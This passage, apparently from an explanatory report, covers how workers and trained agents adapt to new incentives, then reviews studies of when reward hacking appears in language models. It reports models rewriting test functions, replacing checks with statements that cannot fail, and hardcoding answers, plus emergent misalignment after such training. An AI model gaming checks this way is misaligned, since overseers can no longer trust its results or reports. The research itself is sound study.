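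Random assignment may also have failed in Seattle, one of the two cities. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, found that the treated and control families there were not properly balanced. The Denver results held up well, with women reducing their work by 21–22%, close to the original estimate. The doubts about programme length therefore don't extend to whether people responded at all.

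Misreporting is also a problem because families received more money if they reported lower earnings. Burtless notes that the fall in wives' earnings in Seattle and Denver virtually disappears in unemployment insurance records. Some of what looks like a growing work response in the table could therefore be families learning to underreport their earnings.

Even without these problems, comparing three years with five is a weak way to learn about a permanent programme. At 10% interest, $1,000 a year is worth about $2,500 today if it lasts three years, $3,800 if it lasts five and $9,400 if it lasts 30. Extending a programme from three years to five therefore adds less than a fifth of the value that extending it to 30 would add. The three-year and five-year groups could show little or no detectable difference in behaviour even if people would respond very differently to a permanent programme than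 to a test.

The 20-year plans should have been more informative, but only about 150 Denver families had them. Price and Song (2025), in the online appendix to *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, explain that these families learned of the guarantee partway through the experiment and did not end up receiving the payments for 20 years. They mention few significant differences between these families and the rest. The group is too small for this to be strong evidence that duration is unimportant, and some families may have rightly doubted that the payments would last.

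Price and Song's 2016 draft reports that treated adults earned an average of $1,800 a year less than the others after the experiment. If they had only moved their time off into the experiment, they should have worked more once it ended. Perhaps they lost experience or contacts while away from work. The earnings records start in 1978, several years after many of the three-year plans had ended, so they could have missed a brief rebound. Still, the result suggests that temporary terms can permanently change people's work, which Metcalf's model does not allow for.

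A longer test gives people more time to adjust, but it removes the bias from temporary terms only to the extent that people expect the terms to last longer. A firm learns little about a permanent contract by watching a worker for two years if she has known from the start that the new rate would end after that.

### Different pay for the same work

When an experiment puts groups of workers on different terms, some may change their output because they think the difference is unfair. Georgiadis and Powell assume that this does not happen, and the tree-planting experiment avoided the problem by comparing the same people under both arrangements. Resentment in the control group makes the new contract look better than it is. But if the new contract is the less generous one, the workers who receive it may slow down more than they would if everyone had it, which makes it look worse than it is.

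Suppose workers produce 100 units under the old contract and would produce 105 under the new one if everybody had it. If resentment lowers the control group's output by 3 units, the measured gain rises from 5 to 8. If it lowers the test group's output by 3 units instead, the measured gain falls to 2. The firm would see the same gains if workers had responded more or less strongly to the incentive itself.

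Georgiadis and Powell note that workers are often suspicious when a firm revises its performance pay, and may oppose or sabotage the change. A contract that leaves them no worse off reduces this risk, but it does not help colleagues who would have liked the same offer.

A longer test may not remove the resentment. Some workers will get used to the difference, but others will only find out about it after a few weeks, when they compare payslips.

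## How does a reinforcement-learning agent adapt when its reward is changed?

A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't respond to a new reward until somebody trains it again. Its behaviour comes from its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and the network's weights, the numbers inside it, determine the probabilities. The reward is a score that software calculates from what the agent does. During training, an algorithm uses the score to adjust the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Designers often freeze the weights after training, before deploying the agent.

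If a team doubles the points that a warehouse robot with frozen weights earns for each parcel, the robot's behaviour will not change, because the points affected it only through training. To test a new reward, the team has to retrain a copy of the robot, so the test window is measured in training steps rather than weeks. Retraining usually starts from the old policy, so early on the copy still behaves much as the robot did under the old reward.

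### How training changes a policy

A common family of training methods, policy gradients, moves the weights in whatever direction raises the expected reward. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, give the standard update as

Δθ ∝ E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ∇ log π(a_t | o_t; θ) ].

θ stands for the weights, o_t for what the agent observes at step t, a_t for the action it takes and r_t for the reward. γ is a discount factor just below 1. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward gives a stronger push towards actions that paid well.

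The simplest case has one situation and a few actions. Each action a has a score θ(a), called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability π(a). Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, show that the logit then changes at the rate

dθ(a)/dt = π(a) U(a),

where U(a), the advantage, is the action's reward minus the average reward under the current policy. The π(a) in this equation means that an action the agent rarely takes gains slowly, however well it pays.

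### An exploit that starts at one in a thousand

Suppose an agent can do the intended task, which earns 1, or use an exploit, which earns 2 under a new reward. The exploit has probability p, so the average reward is 1 + p. The exploit beats the average by 1 − p and the intended task falls short of it by p. The exploit's logit therefore rises at the rate p(1 − p) while the other falls at the same rate, and the gap between them widens at 2p(1 − p). Since a small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much,

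dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

With a step size of one, a unit of time is roughly one update of the weights. If the old policy used the exploit once in a thousand tries, p takes about 506 units to reach 50%, and it stays close to zero for nearly all of that time.

| Probability of the exploit | Time taken | Average reward at the end | Share of intended work at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 452 | 1.01 | 99% |
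| 1% to 10% | 47 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 10% to 50% | 7 | 1.50 | 50% |

A team that stopped after 400 units would see the exploit in about one action in 200. Extending a straight line through the earliest data would predict that the exploit reaches 50% of actions after about 250,000 units, but it actually does so after about 500. The recorded reward would not reveal the problem either, because it rises throughout, even while half of the intended work disappears.

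The same equation applies if the action that earns 2 is a better way of doing the job, so a short retraining run can miss a real improvement for the same reason that it misses an exploit.

### Sampling, exploration and other algorithms

The smooth curve assumes the algorithm uses the exact gradient. In practice, it estimates the gradient from the actions the agent happens to take. Suppose the agent takes one action per update and the algorithm compares the reward with the current average. Almost nothing changes until the agent first tries the exploit. In one training run in ten, the agent will try it within about 105 updates, and in one in ten it still won't have tried it after 2,300. The first try raises the exploit's probability from 0.1% to about 0.7%, and the fourth raises it to about 50%. Two teams that retrain the same agent on the same reward could therefore see very different behaviour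 after 1,000 updates. Averaging over many actions per update brings training closer to the smooth curve.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that training on sampled actions eventually finds the best one in one-situation problems like this. But the method still has the long plateaus of the exact version, and the delay can grow in inverse proportion to the best action's starting probability. The same pattern appears in the two-action example, where an exploit that starts at 0.01% instead of 0.1% needs about 5,000 units to reach 50%.

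Designers often add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, so that the agent goes on exploring. If the bonus has weight τ, the equation becomes

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² [1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p)].

Some algorithms also change how the reward affects the weights. The natural policy gradient corrects for the different effects that the same change in a logit has on rare and common actions. With two actions, where p is the probability of the exploit, this correction cancels one factor of p(1 − p), so the exploit spreads at the rate dp/dt = p(1 − p).

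| Training method | Time from 0.1% to 50% | Probability at which the exploit settles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 506 | 100% |
| With entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 321 | just under 100% |
| With entropy bonus, τ = 1 | 77 | 73% |
| Natural policy gradient | 7 | 100% |

The times in the last row are calculated with exact gradients and aren't strictly comparable with the others, because a step of size one means something different. An agent trained on samples still has to try the exploit before any method can reinforce it. Even so, with the same reward and starting policy, a test window of 100 updates could miss the exploit completely under one algorithm and show it at full strength under another.

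A large entropy bonus speeds up discovery but stops the agent from settling fully on its best action. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) reports this trade-off in simulations with ten actions. From a bad starting point, agents with a fixed bonus quickly left the flat region where plain training stalls but could not reach the best policy. Reducing the bonus in stages avoided this problem.

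### Settling on a second-best action

With three or more actions, an agent can appear to have finished adapting when it has not. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent starts by taking the worst action 94% of the time, the middle one 5% and the best one 1%. Training first makes the middle action more likely and the best action less likely. The agent needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from the middle action. If the two better actions swap their starting probabilities, it comes close to the best policy within 100 updates.

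The agent shifts to the middle action first because it takes that action five times as often as the best one. While the agent still takes the worst action most of the time, the average reward is low and both better actions earn much more than average, so the logit of the more frequent one rises faster. Once the middle action dominates, the best action has an advantage of only about 0.1 and the agent rarely takes it.

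If the middle action is a mild exploit and the highest-reward action is a serious one, a team could see the agent's behaviour level off at the mild exploit, judge it tolerable, and release the new reward thousands of updates too early. Roth and Erev's simulated players could mislead an observer in the same way, because they stayed near one way of dividing money for a very long time.

An exploit that takes several steps can take even longer to learn. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task with a chain of situations, in which training keeps lowering the logit of the best action in later situations until the agent has learned to act well in earlier ones.

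Mei and Osband's method, the delightful policy gradient, gives less weight to evidence from actions that did worse than average, especially rare ones. In the three-action example, the agent escapes much faster because the worst action no longer makes the middle one look good. The method would not shorten the wait in the two-action example, because the only difficulty there is that the exploit is rare. Its guarantees can also fail when different situations share weights, as in a neural network, although Mei and Osband found that the method still beat the plain one from bad starting points on an image-recognition task.

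### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Not every change in reward alters the behaviour that earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes are safe in this sense. A designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number. She can also add a bonus for moving from state s to state s′ if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

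Potential-based shaping changes an agent's reward by adding a bonus at each step, equal to the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. The potential, Φ, is any function that gives each state a number, such as how close the agent is to its goal. Each potential that one step adds, the next step subtracts. In a task that never ends, with bounded potentials, the discounted bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change its starting state, so the bonuses don't change the ranking of policies.

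An agent can exploit a bonus that lacks this form. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a simulated cyclist that rode in circles under a badly designed bonus. A bonus for every metre towards the goal can cause this if the agent loses nothing for moving away, since it can collect the bonus again on each lap. Under a potential-based bonus, the agent would lose those points as it moved away. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the complete set of changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

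The agent may still behave differently during training. In the two-action example, multiplying both rewards by ten leaves the best action unchanged, but the agent reaches 50% in about 51 units of time instead of 506.

In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate, the Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based shaping bonus to the reward has the same effect as starting training with different Q-values. Suppose one agent receives the bonus and another instead has the potential function, Φ, added to its starting Q-values. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates and, under most common ways of choosing actions, behave identically.

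If those starting Q-values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are high enough and the environment is predictable, every untried action looks promising, and the time grows only polynomially. Two rewards with the same best policy could therefore produce very different results in a short test, and a team might reject one of them because of a difference that would eventually have disappeared.

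### Retraining the old agent or training a new one

The exploit in the two-action example was rare because of earlier training. Suppose the old reward gave the intended task one point more than the exploit, and the agent began with both equally likely. Training then took 506 units of time to reduce the exploit's probability to 0.1%. Under the new reward, it takes another 506 units to return to 50% and 54 more to reach 99%. A new agent that starts at 50% under the new reward reaches 99% in 54 units, about a tenth of the 560 that the trained agent needs.

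Real tasks also involve skills that both rewards require. A walking robot retrained to carry parcels doesn't have to learn to walk again, so starting from the old policy usually saves time, except where the agent has to unlearn habits that the new reward discourages. Retraining the old agent shows what a team will see if it updates its existing system, while training a new agent gives a better idea of the behaviour that the new reward produces without the old habits.

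Networks that have trained for a long time can also become worse at learning, which is called loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network. The cause is unknown. A common remedy is to reset some or all of the weights from time to time. Some methods keep several networks and reset them in turn.

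*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two ways a network can fail to adapt to new data. It may no longer be able to fit the data, or it may fit the data but do badly on cases it hasn't seen. The paper links this failure partly to growth in the weights, since an update of a given size makes less difference to large weights than to small ones. Raising the learning rate again makes the updates larger and can restore much of the network's early ability to learn.

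Slow adaptation can therefore occur because the agent rarely tries an action or because its network has become hard to change, and the remedies differ. An entropy bonus gives a rare action more chances but doesn't make the network easier to change. A full reset addresses both problems, but the agent must then relearn everything. A team that saw no response to a new reward could train a fresh copy for comparison. If the fresh copy adapted faster, the team still couldn't tell from this alone which of the two causes was responsible.

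The evidence on when plasticity declines is recent and covers few tasks. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew as the agents' observations became noisier. But in the hardest noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their estimates of future reward were unstable. The study varied the noise and not the reward, so its results are only indirect evidence of how an agent adapts to a new contract.

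### Workers in a simulated economy

Zheng and colleagues trained agents as workers in a small simulated economy and changed the taxes they paid. In each run, four or ten agents spend ten tax years gathering wood and stone, trading them, and building houses. Each house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. An agent's reward rises with its money after tax and falls with the labour it has done, so each tax schedule is in effect a different contract.

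The agents trained without taxes for tens of millions of steps, then with taxes for a billion more. The researchers introduced labour costs gradually, because agents that faced the full cost while still exploring could settle into doing nothing. They also raised the maximum tax rate in stages. So the order in which agents encounter the terms of a contract can affect whether they ever find the behaviour that suits them best.

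These agents receive the current tax rates as an input, so a single policy trained under many different rates can respond to a new schedule at once, without retraining. This only partly solves the problem of frozen weights, because the response comes from earlier training and may be poor if the new schedule is unlike any used in that training.

High-earning agents learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes, a form of income shifting that nobody had programmed. Suppose tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, but one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 60. The agents did not shift income under a schedule modelled on American federal income tax, where rates rise with income and shifting would increase their tax. A designer who had watched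 agents only under that schedule would not have seen this behaviour.

The measured response to a tax can also mislead a planner in the simulation. Economists describe this response by an elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. An ordinary regression on the agents' incomes and taxes gave an elasticity of about 0.87. But when Zheng and colleagues set tax rates using a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, they got the best results by assuming an elasticity of about 3.

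Much of the difference came from trade between agents. A higher tax on top incomes led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered prices and reduced the incomes of agents who never came near the top bracket. The regression treats each agent's response as independent of the others'.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a planner to set the taxes. With four agents, it improved the product of equality and total income by more than 12% over Saez's formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this ranking depends on how welfare is measured and on agents responding only in ways the simulation allows. The agents could move income between years, for example, but could not hide it, as some of the self-employed Americans did to claim a larger tax credit.

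### Bidders that learn by trial and error

Simulations have produced conflicting results about what happens when an auction changes its payment rule. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had Q-learning agents bid against each other repeatedly. The agents learned to compete in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. In first-price auctions they settled on low bids, as if they had agreed to keep prices down, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

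Suppose, for example, that an item is worth $1 to each of two agents and both bid 30 cents, so each wins half the time and earns 35 cents on average. In a second-price auction, an agent that tries any higher bid wins every time and still pays 30 cents, so it earns 70 cents. In a first-price auction, an agent that bids 35 cents earns 65 cents, but one that bids 90 cents earns only 10 cents. A random higher bid therefore raises an agent's earnings much less often in the first-price auction. When Banchio and Skrzypacz told the agents the lowest bid that would have won, the agents could update their estimates for every bid at once, and first-price auctions became highly competitive.

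The low bids also depend on the agents' initial Q-values, as *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found when it replicated the simulation. These Q-values began at 1/(1 − γ), the value of winning a dollar for nothing in every round forever. By Wiewiora's theorem, starting there is the same as starting at zero and subtracting a dollar from the reward in every round. This deduction can change the bids the agents settle on, even though it can't change which bid is best.

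The published version, *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), used other standard learning methods, with bidders whose values changed from round to round. Over ten million rounds, three bidders came close to the equilibrium, where none could gain by bidding differently. There was no sign of systematically suppressed bids.

Revenue still fell in first-price auctions if the agents maximised their return on investment, meaning profit divided by the price paid. Firms that bid on behalf of advertisers often have this goal. Suppose an ad is worth $1. Cutting the price from 50 cents to 25 raises the profit by half, from 50 cents to 75, but triples the return, from 100% to 300%. A bidder that maximises return therefore has more reason to bid low and accept winning less often.

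In a first-price auction with three bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything between $0 and $1, profit-maximisers bid about two-thirds of their value and return-maximisers bid about half. Ignoring the small minimum price in the simulation, the auction earns an average of 50 cents from profit-maximisers and 37.5 cents from return-maximisers. A second-price auction earns an average of 50 cents from either kind. So a publisher whose revenue dropped after switching to first-price auctions couldn't conclude from that alone that the bidders were colluding. Bichler and colleagues add that their results don't show collusion to be unlikely in real markets, where conditions keep changing and bidding software is more complex.

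*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) compares several kinds of bidding software. The payment rule made little difference to revenue with simple Q-learning agents. Second-price auctions earned more with contextual bandits, which adjust their choices to the circumstances of each auction, but less with pacing algorithms, which control how quickly a bidder spends its budget. A simulation of adapted behaviour is therefore only as accurate as its assumptions about how the agents learn and what they optimise for, which auction platforms usually don't know.

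### People under the same rules

People and trained agents both have difficulty learning about actions they don't take, but in auctions this led to opposite errors. The human-run advertising campaigns that Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied kept bidding too much after a switch to first-price rules, while Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents learned to bid too little. This is probably partly because the advertisers were used to bidding their full value, whereas the agents did not start with that habit.

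Some causes of human adaptation have no counterpart in these agents. A payment that is the same whatever the agent does does not change which policy earns the most reward, so nothing in the agent's training corresponds to the tea pluckers' burst of effort after their raise. Describing a bonus as a loss, as Hossain and List did in their factory experiment, would affect an agent only if it changed the reward values or what the agent observes.

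Exploits can also spread differently among simulated workers than among people. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first version of the project, explains that all the workers in the simulated economy share one set of weights, so a trick that one of them discovers is soon available to the others. People have to see or hear about a trick that someone else has discovered.

That first version also included an experiment in which people earned real money by controlling workers in a simplified economy without trade. They produced less than the trained agents, so the researchers scaled the tax brackets down to a third. Participants often blocked others from reaching wood and stone, which the agents had not learned to do. A tax schedule from the simulation did about as well as Saez's formula at balancing equality and total income. It did significantly better than all the alternatives on a measure that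 gave more weight to poorer participants.

The results are encouraging for the use of simulated agents, but they compare people and agents at different stages of adaptation. The agents had trained for at least a million simulated tax years. In a session, a participant played four five-minute rounds, each with ten tax years and a different tax system, after some practice without tax information. The researchers noticed that people's strategies improved with experience, and randomised the order of the tax systems so that this would not favour any of them. People still had only five minutes at a time to find a way round each system.

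## At what point in training do exploits of the reward appear?

In the two-action example, an exploit barely appeared for most of training and then became dominant within a few dozen updates. Several recent studies of language models report exploit rates step by step, so we can check whether exploits of real rewards appear this way. Many do, but some models try an exploit from the first step, and some drop it for a while before returning to it.

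Researchers need two measures of each answer to count exploits. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward, which training doesn't use, measures what the designer wants. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where both can be measured exactly. A language model has to combine a set of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it, but the model can edit both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the answer reaches the original target under the rules. An answer that scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward is an exploit, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking. In most practical tasks the true reward is hard to measure, so teams often have only the proxy.

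### Early evidence from games and simulations

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The agents' strategies went through six phases, each of which pressured the opposing team to adapt. For example, hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, which led seekers to learn to use ramps to get over obstacles. Someone who stopped watching once the shelters appeared could easily have thought that the strategies had stopped changing.

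In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt instead varied the agents' capacity, training them on nine flawed proxy rewards in four environments. Some proxies had the right goals but the wrong weights, such as a traffic-control reward that gave too much weight to commuting time and too little to emissions. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four, behaviour changed abruptly as the researchers increased model capacity. Testing a small agent could therefore fail to reveal a flaw in the reward that a larger agent would exploit.

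In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a more gradual decline. They optimised language models against a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A second "gold" reward model supplied the true reward in place of human judges. The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

They related the gold score to d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the one it started with. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

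R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy reward model and the data used to train it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

log d = α/β − 1.

The gain disappears when log d = α/β. At that point d, the distance from the start, is about 2.7 times what it was at the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at log d = 1.5, a KL divergence of about 20.

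| KL divergence from the starting policy | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 0.00 |

A team that stopped at a divergence of 10 would already have 95% of the maximum gain, and the true score would still be rising. If the team continued to 100 because of that rise, it would lose more than half of what it had gained.

The rise and fall is better established than the exact position of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits training methods that use no separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in d fits about as well. A team also can't look up its own peak in advance because, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and his co-authors found no explicit rule for how the curve changes with the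 amount of preference data. The curve is plotted against distance rather than time, so it doesn't show how many training steps remain before the peak.

### How quickly does a planted exploit spread?

A gradual decline gives a team some time to notice it. Exploits in writing and coding tasks have often spread much faster.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the company planted exploits. A language model with a billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run gave extra reward for one word. The instructions never mentioned the word, so training could reinforce it only after the model happened to use it.

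| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday", which has no natural place in a story about an ancient forest, was in nearly half of the stories by step 100. The relationship is uncertain for the rarest words because the starting percentages all seem to be counts out of 640 stories, which would mean the figure for "Tuesday" came from a single story.

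In other runs, the model wrote short texts under explicit rules, such as using no commas, and the hidden word was "silver". The word's frequency stayed close to zero, then rose to about half of all texts over roughly 20 steps. The timing of the rise depended on the visible task. When the model had to satisfy every rule to score anything, which it almost never did, half of the texts contained the word by step 38. When only the easiest rule counted, which the model satisfied from the start, the word reached that level by step 47. When the score was an average over all the rules, it did so by step 58, or by step 77 with a slightly easier set of seven rules. A 50-step test would have shown a dominant exploit in the first two versions but not in the other two.

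Prime Intellect attributes the differences to competition between the visible and hidden rewards. The visible task drives most of the change in the model while the model can still improve at it, but once the task is mastered, or if it is too hard for the model to improve at, only the hidden reward is left to gain. The company reports one figure for each version, so chance may account for some of the differences.

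### An exploit that the models tried, dropped and tried again

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a similar effect in programming tasks. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. They also let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests, but never suggested it. They counted an attempt to rewrite the function as an exploit.

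| If a team stopped at | It would see |
|---|---|
| Step 5 | Many attempts to rewrite the tests, most of them unsuccessful |
| Step 20 | Mostly legitimate attempts, few of them correct |
| Step 40 | Successful rewriting of the tests as the main strategy |

The models first tried rewriting the tests, but failed because their own programs could not pass the new ones. From about step 10 they tried to solve the problems instead, but these were often too hard. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that could not fail. Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds. A team that stopped at step 20 could reasonably have concluded that training had fixed the problem.

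Wu and Tang also tested why the exploit came back. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini earned enough reward legitimately and never returned to the exploit, though the weaker Llama model did. They then limited how many correct answers could influence each training step, lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner the exploit returned. A test on easy problems can therefore miss an exploit that would appear on hard ones, even with the same reward and loophole.

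Both models were small, and the researchers gave them access to the tests to study what would happen. The step numbers are specific to this set-up, but the experiment with the limit is fairly strong evidence that a shortage of legitimate reward makes exploits appear earlier.

### Repeated runs with different results

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the largest set of step-by-step records, from 325 training runs with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on LeetCode problems. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half the answers were exploits. In most runs, the instructions mentioned a test function but did not show it, and the model could earn full reward by supplying a weak one of its own.

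As in the two-action example, onset varied considerably even between runs with the same training recipe. The median onset in five runs differed by an average of 24% from the median in five others using the same recipe. For one recipe, which put the problems most prone to exploits last, the difference was 45%.

When Deng and colleagues compared different starting models, a higher exploit rate before training did not always lead to an earlier onset. This seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's results, but Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word. The starting rate probably matters when everything else is equal but can be outweighed by other differences.

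Exploits also appeared earlier when the model wrote more answers to each problem, which gave it more chances to stumble on a rare exploit, and when training started with the easiest problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. Their explanation fits Wu and Tang's experiment.

A fault that is rare early in training can later become the most common. Under a second loophole, a program earned full reward if it gave the right output for the few examples shown in the problem. Early on, most of the programs that passed only those examples were ordinary wrong solutions. Programs with the example answers written into their code were much rarer, but they eventually dominated.

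Different studies' figures for when exploits first appear are not directly comparable. Prime Intellect's model wrote 128 texts per training step, while Deng and colleagues' models usually wrote 256 programs per step. Deng and colleagues also counted some failed attempts as exploits, while Khalifa and colleagues counted only successful ones.

Agents can also start exploiting a reward without retraining if they have a record of their earlier attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models with frozen weights played a series of text games and could draw on what had happened in earlier ones. Three of the five models found an exploit, often only after several games. Once a model had used an exploit, it almost always did so again. A single-game test would have missed many of these exploits.

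### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning begins

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on their number puzzle by reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test, while the others got better at the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a common preparatory stage, in which a model learns to imitate answers from a stronger one, in this case OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it occasionally tampered with the files. They kept every answer that passed the test, as developers often do, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples were exploits.

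After this stage, the models still almost never exploited the test. But once reinforcement learning began, most of them learned to do so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned the exploit in the first experiment, reached an exploit rate of 96% in the final evaluation. Some models stopped solving puzzles legitimately as the exploit became more common. Llama-3.1-8B's exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, so the examples did not affect every model.

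A team that tested its reward on the original Qwen2.5-7B, or measured exploits just after the preparatory stage, would have concluded that the reward was safe for that model.

The share of exploits among the examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's exploit rate stayed below 20% with the full set, which contained roughly 187 exploits, but reached about 80% with a smaller set of 2,000 examples that contained 100. Larger shares made the model start exploiting sooner but did not raise its final rate much. In two other small models, larger shares led to both an earlier start and a higher final rate.

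In that experiment, the exploits entered the data by accident. Other researchers deliberately teach models about exploits to make sure the exploits appear. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used two such methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems with three known loopholes, such as ending the program before the tests could run.

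In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. In the other version, the instructions did not mention the loopholes, but the models first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing them. These models used the loopholes very rarely before reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models then learned to exploit them, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

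The researchers had also chosen problems that were hard to solve legitimately and increased exploration in the runs with documents. The timing of exploits in these runs is therefore weak evidence of how long a model would take to find the loopholes unaided. The runs are more useful for studying what a model does after it has learned an exploit.

Instructions can change when an exploit appears, sometimes in unexpected ways. When Prime Intellect told its model not to write about metals, the model learned to exploit the reward for "silver" at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. The instruction also sped up learning in a larger model, but by less. The company suggests that mentioning metals made the word more likely, even though the instruction was to avoid them. In contrast, Golechha and colleagues' model learned to exploit the tests soonest when the instructions asked it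 to.

### Changes outside the trained task

An exploit learned in one task can affect behaviour in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to exploit the company's own coding rewards also showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests. When Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this result with open models, they mostly got exploits without the consistent misalignment.

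The clearest change was on a test called Frame Colleague. After training on documents and then on the flawed reward, one Olmo model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned responses 65% of the time on this test, but no more than 5.5% on the others. In a second run of the same model, the Frame Colleague rate was 39%. Training on documents alone had increased misalignment in two of the four models, so the exploits can't account for all of the change. For most runs, the researchers tested only a version from just after exploitation peaked, so it is unclear whether the other misbehaviour began before or after the exploit took hold.

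The evidence that exploits spread to similar tasks is better. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were exploits rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B. The models had learned to tamper with the test in the number puzzle, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their programs. They seem to have carried over a tendency to satisfy the test by any means, not one particular trick. Another language model identified the exploits, and its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

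Training a model to have good values beforehand may not prevent reward exploits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave a GPT-OSS model "character training" and then trained it on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. The model still exploited new tasks that could be passed only by cheating or by writing special handling for the test cases.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi and colleagues at Anthropic compare a model before and after it learned to exploit rewards. The starting version never made unauthorised cyberattacks. They consider learning to exploit rewards a plausible cause of the misalignment behind security incidents involving the company's models.

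### Does correcting the reward remove the exploit?

OpenAI had to correct a reward used to train its commercial models after they developed a habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The exploit was harmless, but it meant that mentioning a goblin could raise an answer's score without improving the answer.

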